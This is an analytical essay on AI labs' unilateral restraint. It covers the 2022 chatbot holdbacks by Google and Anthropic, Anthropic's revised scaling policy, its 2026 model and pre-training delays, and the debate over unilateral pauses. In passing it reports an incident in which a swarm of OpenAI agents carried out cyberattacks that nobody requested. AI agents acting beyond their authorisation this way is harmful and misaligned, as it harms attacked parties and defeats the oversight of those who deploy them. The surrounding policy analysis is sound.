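Anthropic also gained from coming second. ChatGPT showed investors and businesses what a chatbot could do, so Anthropic did not have to persuade them by itself. The boom that followed helped it raise the money it used to catch up. A fair estimate of what Anthropic lost by waiting would subtract these gains from the revenue it missed, although it would presumably have benefited just as much from a boom that Claude had started.

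Google and Anthropic were also unusually well equipped to survive a late start. Google had its search revenue, its own chips and hundreds of millions of users. Anthropic had raised $127 billion by June 2026. Inflection AI was also well funded and released its chatbot after ChatGPT, but Microsoft hired most of its staff in March 2024. Nobody can tell whether an earlier release would have saved Inflection, but its example is evidence against the claim that any developer can let a rival go first and catch up later.

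Holding back their chatbots probably hurt the two companies for about three years but did them no lasting damage. Each kept a finished chatbot private for some months while continuing to train better ones. The harm would have been greater if either had stopped training. The holdbacks would also have mattered more if AI had become decisively powerful in 2024, while OpenAI was far ahead commercially, instead of after the others had caught up.

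### Whether a different leader would have been safer

Some people would say that one downside of restraint was that a less careful lab took the lead. Testing this would require knowing what OpenAI did with its lead that Google or Anthropic would not have done.

Anthropic and OpenAI differed most clearly over work for the American military. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. DW reported that the Pentagon classified Anthropic as a "supply chain security risk", a label it normally reserves for foreign firms, and that OpenAI agreed to supply its own software. Altman said that OpenAI's agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force, so the companies may have disagreed more about who should enforce the limits than about the limits themselves.

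Anthropic and OpenAI did behave differently under the same pressure, but that has little to do with who released a chatbot first. Anthropic already had the Pentagon as a customer when the dispute began, more than three years after ChatGPT's release. OpenAI could have replaced Anthropic even if it had never had the most popular chatbot, as long as its models were good enough.

If Google had had the dominant chatbot, it would not necessarily have refused weapons or surveillance work. In February 2025 it removed from its AI principles a promise not to build weapons or surveillance technology that breaks international norms. Its executives had cited the same principles when they declined to release Meena. Google would probably also have put advertising in the chatbot, since advertising is its main business.

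Anthropic would more plausibly have acted differently as the leader. Because it feared a race, it might have launched more slowly and with less publicity, but ChatGPT also launched quietly and still started one. Once millions of people had signed up for Claude, Google and OpenAI would have hurried to respond, and Anthropic would have needed money to keep up with demand. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told DW that growth would eventually force Anthropic into hard choices and that some of its staff would leave feeling betrayed.

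Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, could also have gained OpenAI's lead through a merger. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, directors briefly spoke to Amodei about merging the two companies under his leadership, according to Reuters. A former OpenAI executive said in a deposition that the board considered the idea "extremely briefly", and Altman was back within days. We would have learned much more from a merger about whether the leader's character matters, because Amodei would have taken over OpenAI's users, models and obligations to Microsoft.

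The closest available evidence of how Anthropic would have led in 2022 comes from the months since it overtook OpenAI in revenue, and those months do not suggest that a change of leader makes competition less intense. In June Amodei called on the industry to pause development, days after Anthropic had filed to go public. The companies have since cut prices to win each other's customers and kept releasing new models. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the AI testing company Arena, told Reuters that whenever Anthropic releases something, people expect OpenAI to follow soon, "and vice versa". However, Anthropic took the lead in a race that was already under way, with a rival close behind. In 2022 it would have had a chance to set the pace from the start, and later events cannot show how it would have used that chance.

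## What the record says about slowing down alone

Anthropic held Claude back in 2022 without asking any rival to do the same, but it now argues that a company achieves little by stopping alone. In 2023 it adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, its own set of safety rules. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original rules committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of ability. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic issued a new version without that commitment.

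Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that the danger to the world depends on what every leading developer does. If one paused to improve its safety measures while others went ahead without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said at the time that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training models while competitors pressed ahead, as Nolan (2026) recalled in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

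Marina Favaro and Jack Clark made the argument more bluntly in June, in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. They wrote that a unilateral pause, in which one developer stops training more capable models while others continue, could begin immediately, but "it would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider public discussion they want. If a slowdown let the least cautious developers catch up, everyone could be less safe. They would prefer that several well-funded labs in more than one country stop under the same conditions and be able to check on each other. Anthropic expects it would join such a pause.

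A company that wants to keep training has a reason to believe that stopping would be useless. Favaro and Clark also published their post a week after Anthropic filed confidentially to sell shares, and Nolan reported that some observers suspected hype. But the argument is worth answering, because the events of 2022 seem to support it. Anthropic delayed Claude, which Favaro and Clark do not mention, and OpenAI became the front-runner.

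Anthropic sees more value in stopping alone under an exception in its new policy. The exception covers "highly capable" models, which Anthropic roughly defines as those that could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it promises to delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic therefore accepts that a leader can delay progress by stopping alone, but only for about as long as its lead.

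That promise will seldom apply, because companies hide their best models from each other. In the autumn of 2022 few people outside OpenAI knew that GPT-4 existed, so Anthropic could easily have thought it was ahead when it was behind. Today Anthropic's best public model is level with OpenAI's, and the company could reasonably say that it has no lead to give up.

### What the 2022 cases can test

Favaro and Clark predict that a company that stops alone will lose the lead and that the world will gain little in return. Google and Anthropic did lose users and revenue to OpenAI for about three years. Their holdbacks also delayed the public's access to a capable chatbot by some months, about three months because of Anthropic and probably more because of Google. But they probably delayed later AI systems by only weeks, so the two predictions describe 2022 fairly well for someone who worries about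 those later systems.

Conclusions from the 2022 cases are much less certain for a pause in training, because Google and Anthropic withheld only their products. Both kept improving their models, which is why they could release chatbots within four months of ChatGPT and eventually catch up. A company that had stopped training would have had no better model to release, so these cases understate how far behind it would have fallen.

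These cases also make slowing down alone look less effective than it can be. Withholding a chatbot slows progress at the frontier only by delaying the investment and competition its release would attract. If the company with the most advanced models stops training them, the frontier stops moving until someone else catches up.

The labs that held back chatbots in 2022 also did not invite rivals to do the same. Google said publicly that it was being cautious but never asked others to wait, and Anthropic said nothing about its decision until March 2023. OpenAI therefore had no invitation to reject. Restraint can spread when people know about it, as it did for six months after OpenAI announced that it was withholding GPT-2. But most of the groups that kept their copies of GPT-2 private had little money at stake, so they are a poor guide to what trillion-dollar companies would do.

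### Restraint as a signal

Someone who thinks Anthropic was right to wait could argue that the main benefit was showing others that it was serious about safety. *Decoding Intentions*, a paper by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published in October 2023, makes a similar case. It uses Claude's delay as an example of a costly signal, meaning an action that requires too much sacrifice for someone insincere to take. A company that keeps a product off the market gives up customers, which makes its claim to care about safety easier to believe. Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time, so she was praising a competitor.

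Anthropic gave something up by delaying Claude, but a signal of caution also has to reach the people it is meant to influence while they can still act on it, and hardly anyone saw this one. OpenAI apparently took the rumour of Claude as a sign of an imminent launch, and Anthropic explained the delay only after the race had begun. By then, outsiders had to take its word that it had waited out of caution and not because Claude was unfinished or computing power was short.

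A company's reputation for restraint could still influence its rivals later, through the people it hires. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, says that when someone joins the company because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and thinks people underestimate it. Companies plausibly do compete for staff in this way, but Amodei is judging his own strategy. Copying a safety test also costs a company far less than copying a decision not to sell its product.

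Amodei also acknowledges that a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". In 2022, Anthropic mostly accelerated the field. No one has identified a company that copied its restraint, and the rumour of Anthropic's chatbot made OpenAI hurry.

Another drawback of holding back chatbots was that the public and governments started paying attention to AI later. Anthropic's holdback delayed the first capable chatbot by about three months, but later AI systems by probably one to three weeks. Governments therefore had about ten to 12 weeks less between seeing what chatbots could do and having to deal with any particular later system. This made no difference if they would have ignored the warning anyway. But the blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, dates the improved prospects for a worldwide pause to about 2023, when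 ordinary people realized what ChatGPT meant, which suggests that the lost weeks had some value.

It is harder to say what safety researchers would have done with extra time so early. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers. He compares studying the dangers with those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This seems to conflict with his remark seven months earlier that holding Claude back had gained the world a few months. He could reply that postponing a race is useful even if nobody learns much in the meantime. But if the early months were worth little to researchers, their main value may have been in warning everyone else, and a company that keeps its chatbot hidden gives the public less warning.

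### The announced holdbacks of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic kept its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic reported that in the first weeks the model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities, so many that the main difficulty became fixing them fast enough. A delay of a few months can help a lot when defenders have specific work to do in that time. In August the British government's AI institute estimated that the best downloadable models were four to seven months behind in computer security, which roughly indicates how long defenders had.

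The Mythos holdback did not slow Anthropic. Its staff were already using the model in March, when the company polled 130 people across its research teams. The median respondent reported getting about four times as much done with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. When LaMDA and the first Claude were held back, they could not do much of their developers' work. A model that can do that work helps its developer build the next one, so withholding it from the public may now widen the leader's advantage.

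In August OpenAI released its model Astra more slowly than usual. It still released GPT-6.2 by November, so the slower release did not stop its researchers from moving on to another version. A slow release, like GPT-4's in 2022 and 2023, mainly affects when people outside the company can use a model.

Anthropic's step in November went further because it affected training. The company announced it would delay pre-training, the stage before fine-tuning, until at least January. The delay is short, and the later stages of training have produced much of the recent progress, so the effect will be small unless Anthropic slows those stages too. Rivals have had only a few weeks to respond.

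Governments have given this year's promises more attention than they could have given a secret decision in 2022. In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, whether or not competitors did so. By the end of November, he could report that evaluators had started work and that a White House accord had called for similar steps across the industry. The United States had also set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Anthropic's example may have helped, but so did fear after the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident that summer, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. A company also gives up much less by letting evaluators in than by stopping work, so the accord is weak evidence that governments or rivals would respond to a pause.

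### The dispute over SURA

In *Against SURA*, posted on 31 October, Alexander divides the plans for surviving advanced AI into two groups. Plan A is a worldwide pause, hopefully lasting decades. Plan C is for a world where nobody can arrange one. Under it, the companies that take the dangers most seriously would get as far ahead as they can, then agree among themselves to stop for as long as their joint lead lasts. They would "burn the lead" by using that time for safety research with nearly superintelligent AI, and release the result just before the next company catches up. Alexander calls the plan dangerous but can't think of a better one if the race continues.

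Alexander objects to a view he calls SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". It holds that a company that understands the danger must stop regardless of what its rivals do, that its employees should quit, and that countries should restrict AI even if others keep racing. He thinks this would give up the chance of carrying out Plan C while raising the chance of Plan A only slightly, if at all.

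The record of 2022 supports his assumption that a company can gain only as much time as its lead allows. It gives less reason to expect that companies would stop when they needed to. Anthropic gave up a small lead in 2022, when it had few investors to answer to. Since then, it has dropped its promise to pause, sold shares to the public and become one of the most valuable companies in the world. Plan C also requires the leading companies to understand each other's intentions, and OpenAI completely misread Anthropic's.

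Nicholas Decker, who writes about economics, took Alexander's side in *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026). He argues that safety is expensive and that a company can afford it only with a lead over its competitors and some market power. If the leaders paused, he says, trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take bigger risks. The AI company Mechanize sponsored his post, though he says his views are independent. OpenAI's rush to test ChatGPT and Google's lower standards for Bard fit his account of close races. OpenAI also spent six months making GPT-4 safer when no other company is known to have had a comparable model. Decker is probably right that a lead makes caution easier, but a company has to choose to use it that way.

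Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, thinks Alexander attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that a leading lab announce that it has stopped its largest training runs, and perhaps its smaller experiments aimed at making AI more capable. It would start training again if other labs did not follow. Its staff would move to safety research and to improving existing products instead of losing their jobs. The lab could define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much simpler than negotiating a definition with competitors. It could then tighten the definition as others joined.

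A conditional pause of this kind avoids several problems of the 2022 holdbacks. Rivals would know about the pause and what the company wanted from them. The public would still have the company's latest models, and so would still get the warning they provide. The company would fall behind by no more than the length of the pause. Google and Anthropic recovered from a late start in selling chatbots, which suggests that a delay of a few months need not ruin a strong company, although neither had stopped training.

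Irving also disputes that it is easier to get companies to promise a conditional pause than to get them to pause. A company that makes such a promise has to judge from ambiguous evidence whether the conditions hold, and companies do not usually act on that kind of evidence. Anthropic's statement that it would stop if others verifiably did is a promise of this type. Irving's own proposal has some of the same problem, because the company would still have to decide whether its rivals had done enough to count as joining. A fixed deadline would make that decision easier.

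In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz argues that anyone helping to make something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. He agrees with Alexander that a worldwide pause is the best plan but probably won't happen, so much of the hope of success lies in Plan C. He calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he thinks that moderate steps towards SURA probably help Plan C too, even if extreme ones could hurt it, and that the practical differences between the two sides are smaller than they look. What happened in 2022 is relevant to the excuse that others will build a dangerous technology anyway, since in that case they did so within months. It can't settle whether building such a technology is wrong when others will build it anyway.

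Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made a different objection in *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik 2026). He argues that Plan C is in practice the same as racing, because in both cases people who believe they are the good ones speed up so that they will be ahead when it matters. He prefers rules that would make the world better if everyone followed them, and he thinks a rule that the good side should race fails that test because every side believes it is the good one. He has only medium confidence in these arguments.

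Anthropic's early history gives Buterin's worry some support. A careful company can speed up a race simply by being good at the technology, and rumours about Claude seem to have led OpenAI to release ChatGPT earlier.

*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes part of Alexander's answer. Alexander says he also prefers bargains that benefit everyone. His first choice is a pause that includes governments, and his second is one that the most safety-minded companies work out among themselves. He accepts that they might fail to agree. So he and Buterin largely agree about what companies should attempt, but disagree about whether a company that intends to stop later should race now.

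The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose plans Alexander adapted, wants the United States to stop first and negotiate afterwards. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) calls for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that America is serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing. This is Irving's idea on a national scale. It doesn't meet Alexander's definition of SURA because it includes a plan for what to do if the other side keeps going.

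### What Amodei proposes instead

Amodei, who decided to hold Claude back, now wants the industry to slow down without stopping. His September essay gives two reasons. AI has been advancing much faster since the summer because it increasingly helps build the next generation of AI, and the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident convinced him that a more capable swarm with similar faults could do catastrophic damage. He proposes placing outside evaluators inside every leading company, then having democratic governments and companies agree on limits to the rate of progress, then trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He committed Anthropic to taking only the first step without waiting for others.

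In the second essay, at the end of November, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not develop it first and that companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. That promise is odd given his company's argument that one lab stopping would accomplish little, unless he thinks a company shouldn't build something it believes is unsafe even when others will, a view close to Mowshowitz's.

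The promise depends on Anthropic's own judgement of what is safe, and critics doubt that judgement. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Lifland expects that making the risk very small would take a slowdown of many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement.

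Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but Epoch AI and the American government's evaluators estimate that China is only about seven or eight months behind. If every American company stopped together and China did not, they would lose their lead before they had gained a year. Even Amodei's own figures therefore suggest a need for an agreement with China. He wants to seek one and to keep American limits on chip exports, which could lengthen the lead.

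Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, sees Amodei as a problematic messenger because Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when he published his first essay. Karpf agrees that competition makes the dangers worse but doubts that the industry should regulate itself. If every company slowed down at once, the leader would stay ahead, which gives rivals a reason to distrust the proposal. They might more readily believe a company that slowed first and let them gain on it. Still, Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably, so the leaders of at least three competing companies have now said publicly that they like the idea of slowing down, which was not the case in 2022.

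### How much time a training pause could buy

The value of a training pause depends on how far ahead the company is when it pauses. Suppose all companies improve their models at the same speed, and the leader stops training for six months. The frontier stands still only until a rival reaches the point where the leader stopped. The table adds two cases in which a company makes its pause conditional on a rival joining.

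| Position before the pause | What happens | Delay to later systems | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level with a rival | The rival keeps training | None | 6 months behind |
| 4 months ahead | The rival keeps training | 4 months | 2 months behind |
| 8 months ahead | The rival keeps training | 6 months | 2 months ahead |
| Level with a rival | The rival has not joined after 2 months, so the company resumes | None | 2 months behind |
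| Level with a rival, with everyone else 7 months behind | The rival joins after 2 months and both resume together | 4 months | 2 months behind |

A clear leader can delay later systems several times as much by stopping training as by withholding a finished product. Withholding a chatbot for four months probably delays later systems by one to three and a half weeks. If a company that is four months ahead stops training until its rival catches up, later systems arrive four months late. But Anthropic and OpenAI are now level, at least in the models they have released, so if either stopped alone and the other did not change its plans, later systems would arrive on time.

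The table probably understates the delay in one respect. Followers learn from the leader's papers and train on its models' answers, so they may slow down when the leader has nothing new for them to copy. But the company that stops may also lose researchers who want to build more capable models, as Google lost the engineers behind LaMDA, and they may take what they know to a competitor. Progress has also sped up. If METR is right that Anthropic's pace has about doubled since last year, a company that falls two months behind now loses as much ground as it would have lost in four months then.

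If AI companies in 2022 were trying to slow the field, they also kept the wrong things secret. Google published its methods but withheld the product, and people learned that Claude existed but not that Anthropic had decided to wait. A company with that aim should announce that it has stopped and keep its techniques secret.

A lab that stopped would also have to prove that it had. Anthropic points out that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and that a company that secretly continued while others paused could take the lead. Amodei describes evaluators who work inside a company as the key to verifying any commitment to slow down. Letting them in is the one step Anthropic has promised to take alone, and it could make a later pause more credible.

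The remaining condition is that a rival has a reason to respond. OpenAI had little reason in 2022, when its staff saw ChatGPT as a small step. But a company that thinks its next model could do catastrophic damage has more to gain from a pause that its competitors share. The failure of quiet restraint in 2022 is therefore poor evidence of how rivals would respond to an open request to stop now. Anthropic's delay to pre-training is at least public, so OpenAI and Google can follow it, and it is short enough that Anthropic can recover if they don't.
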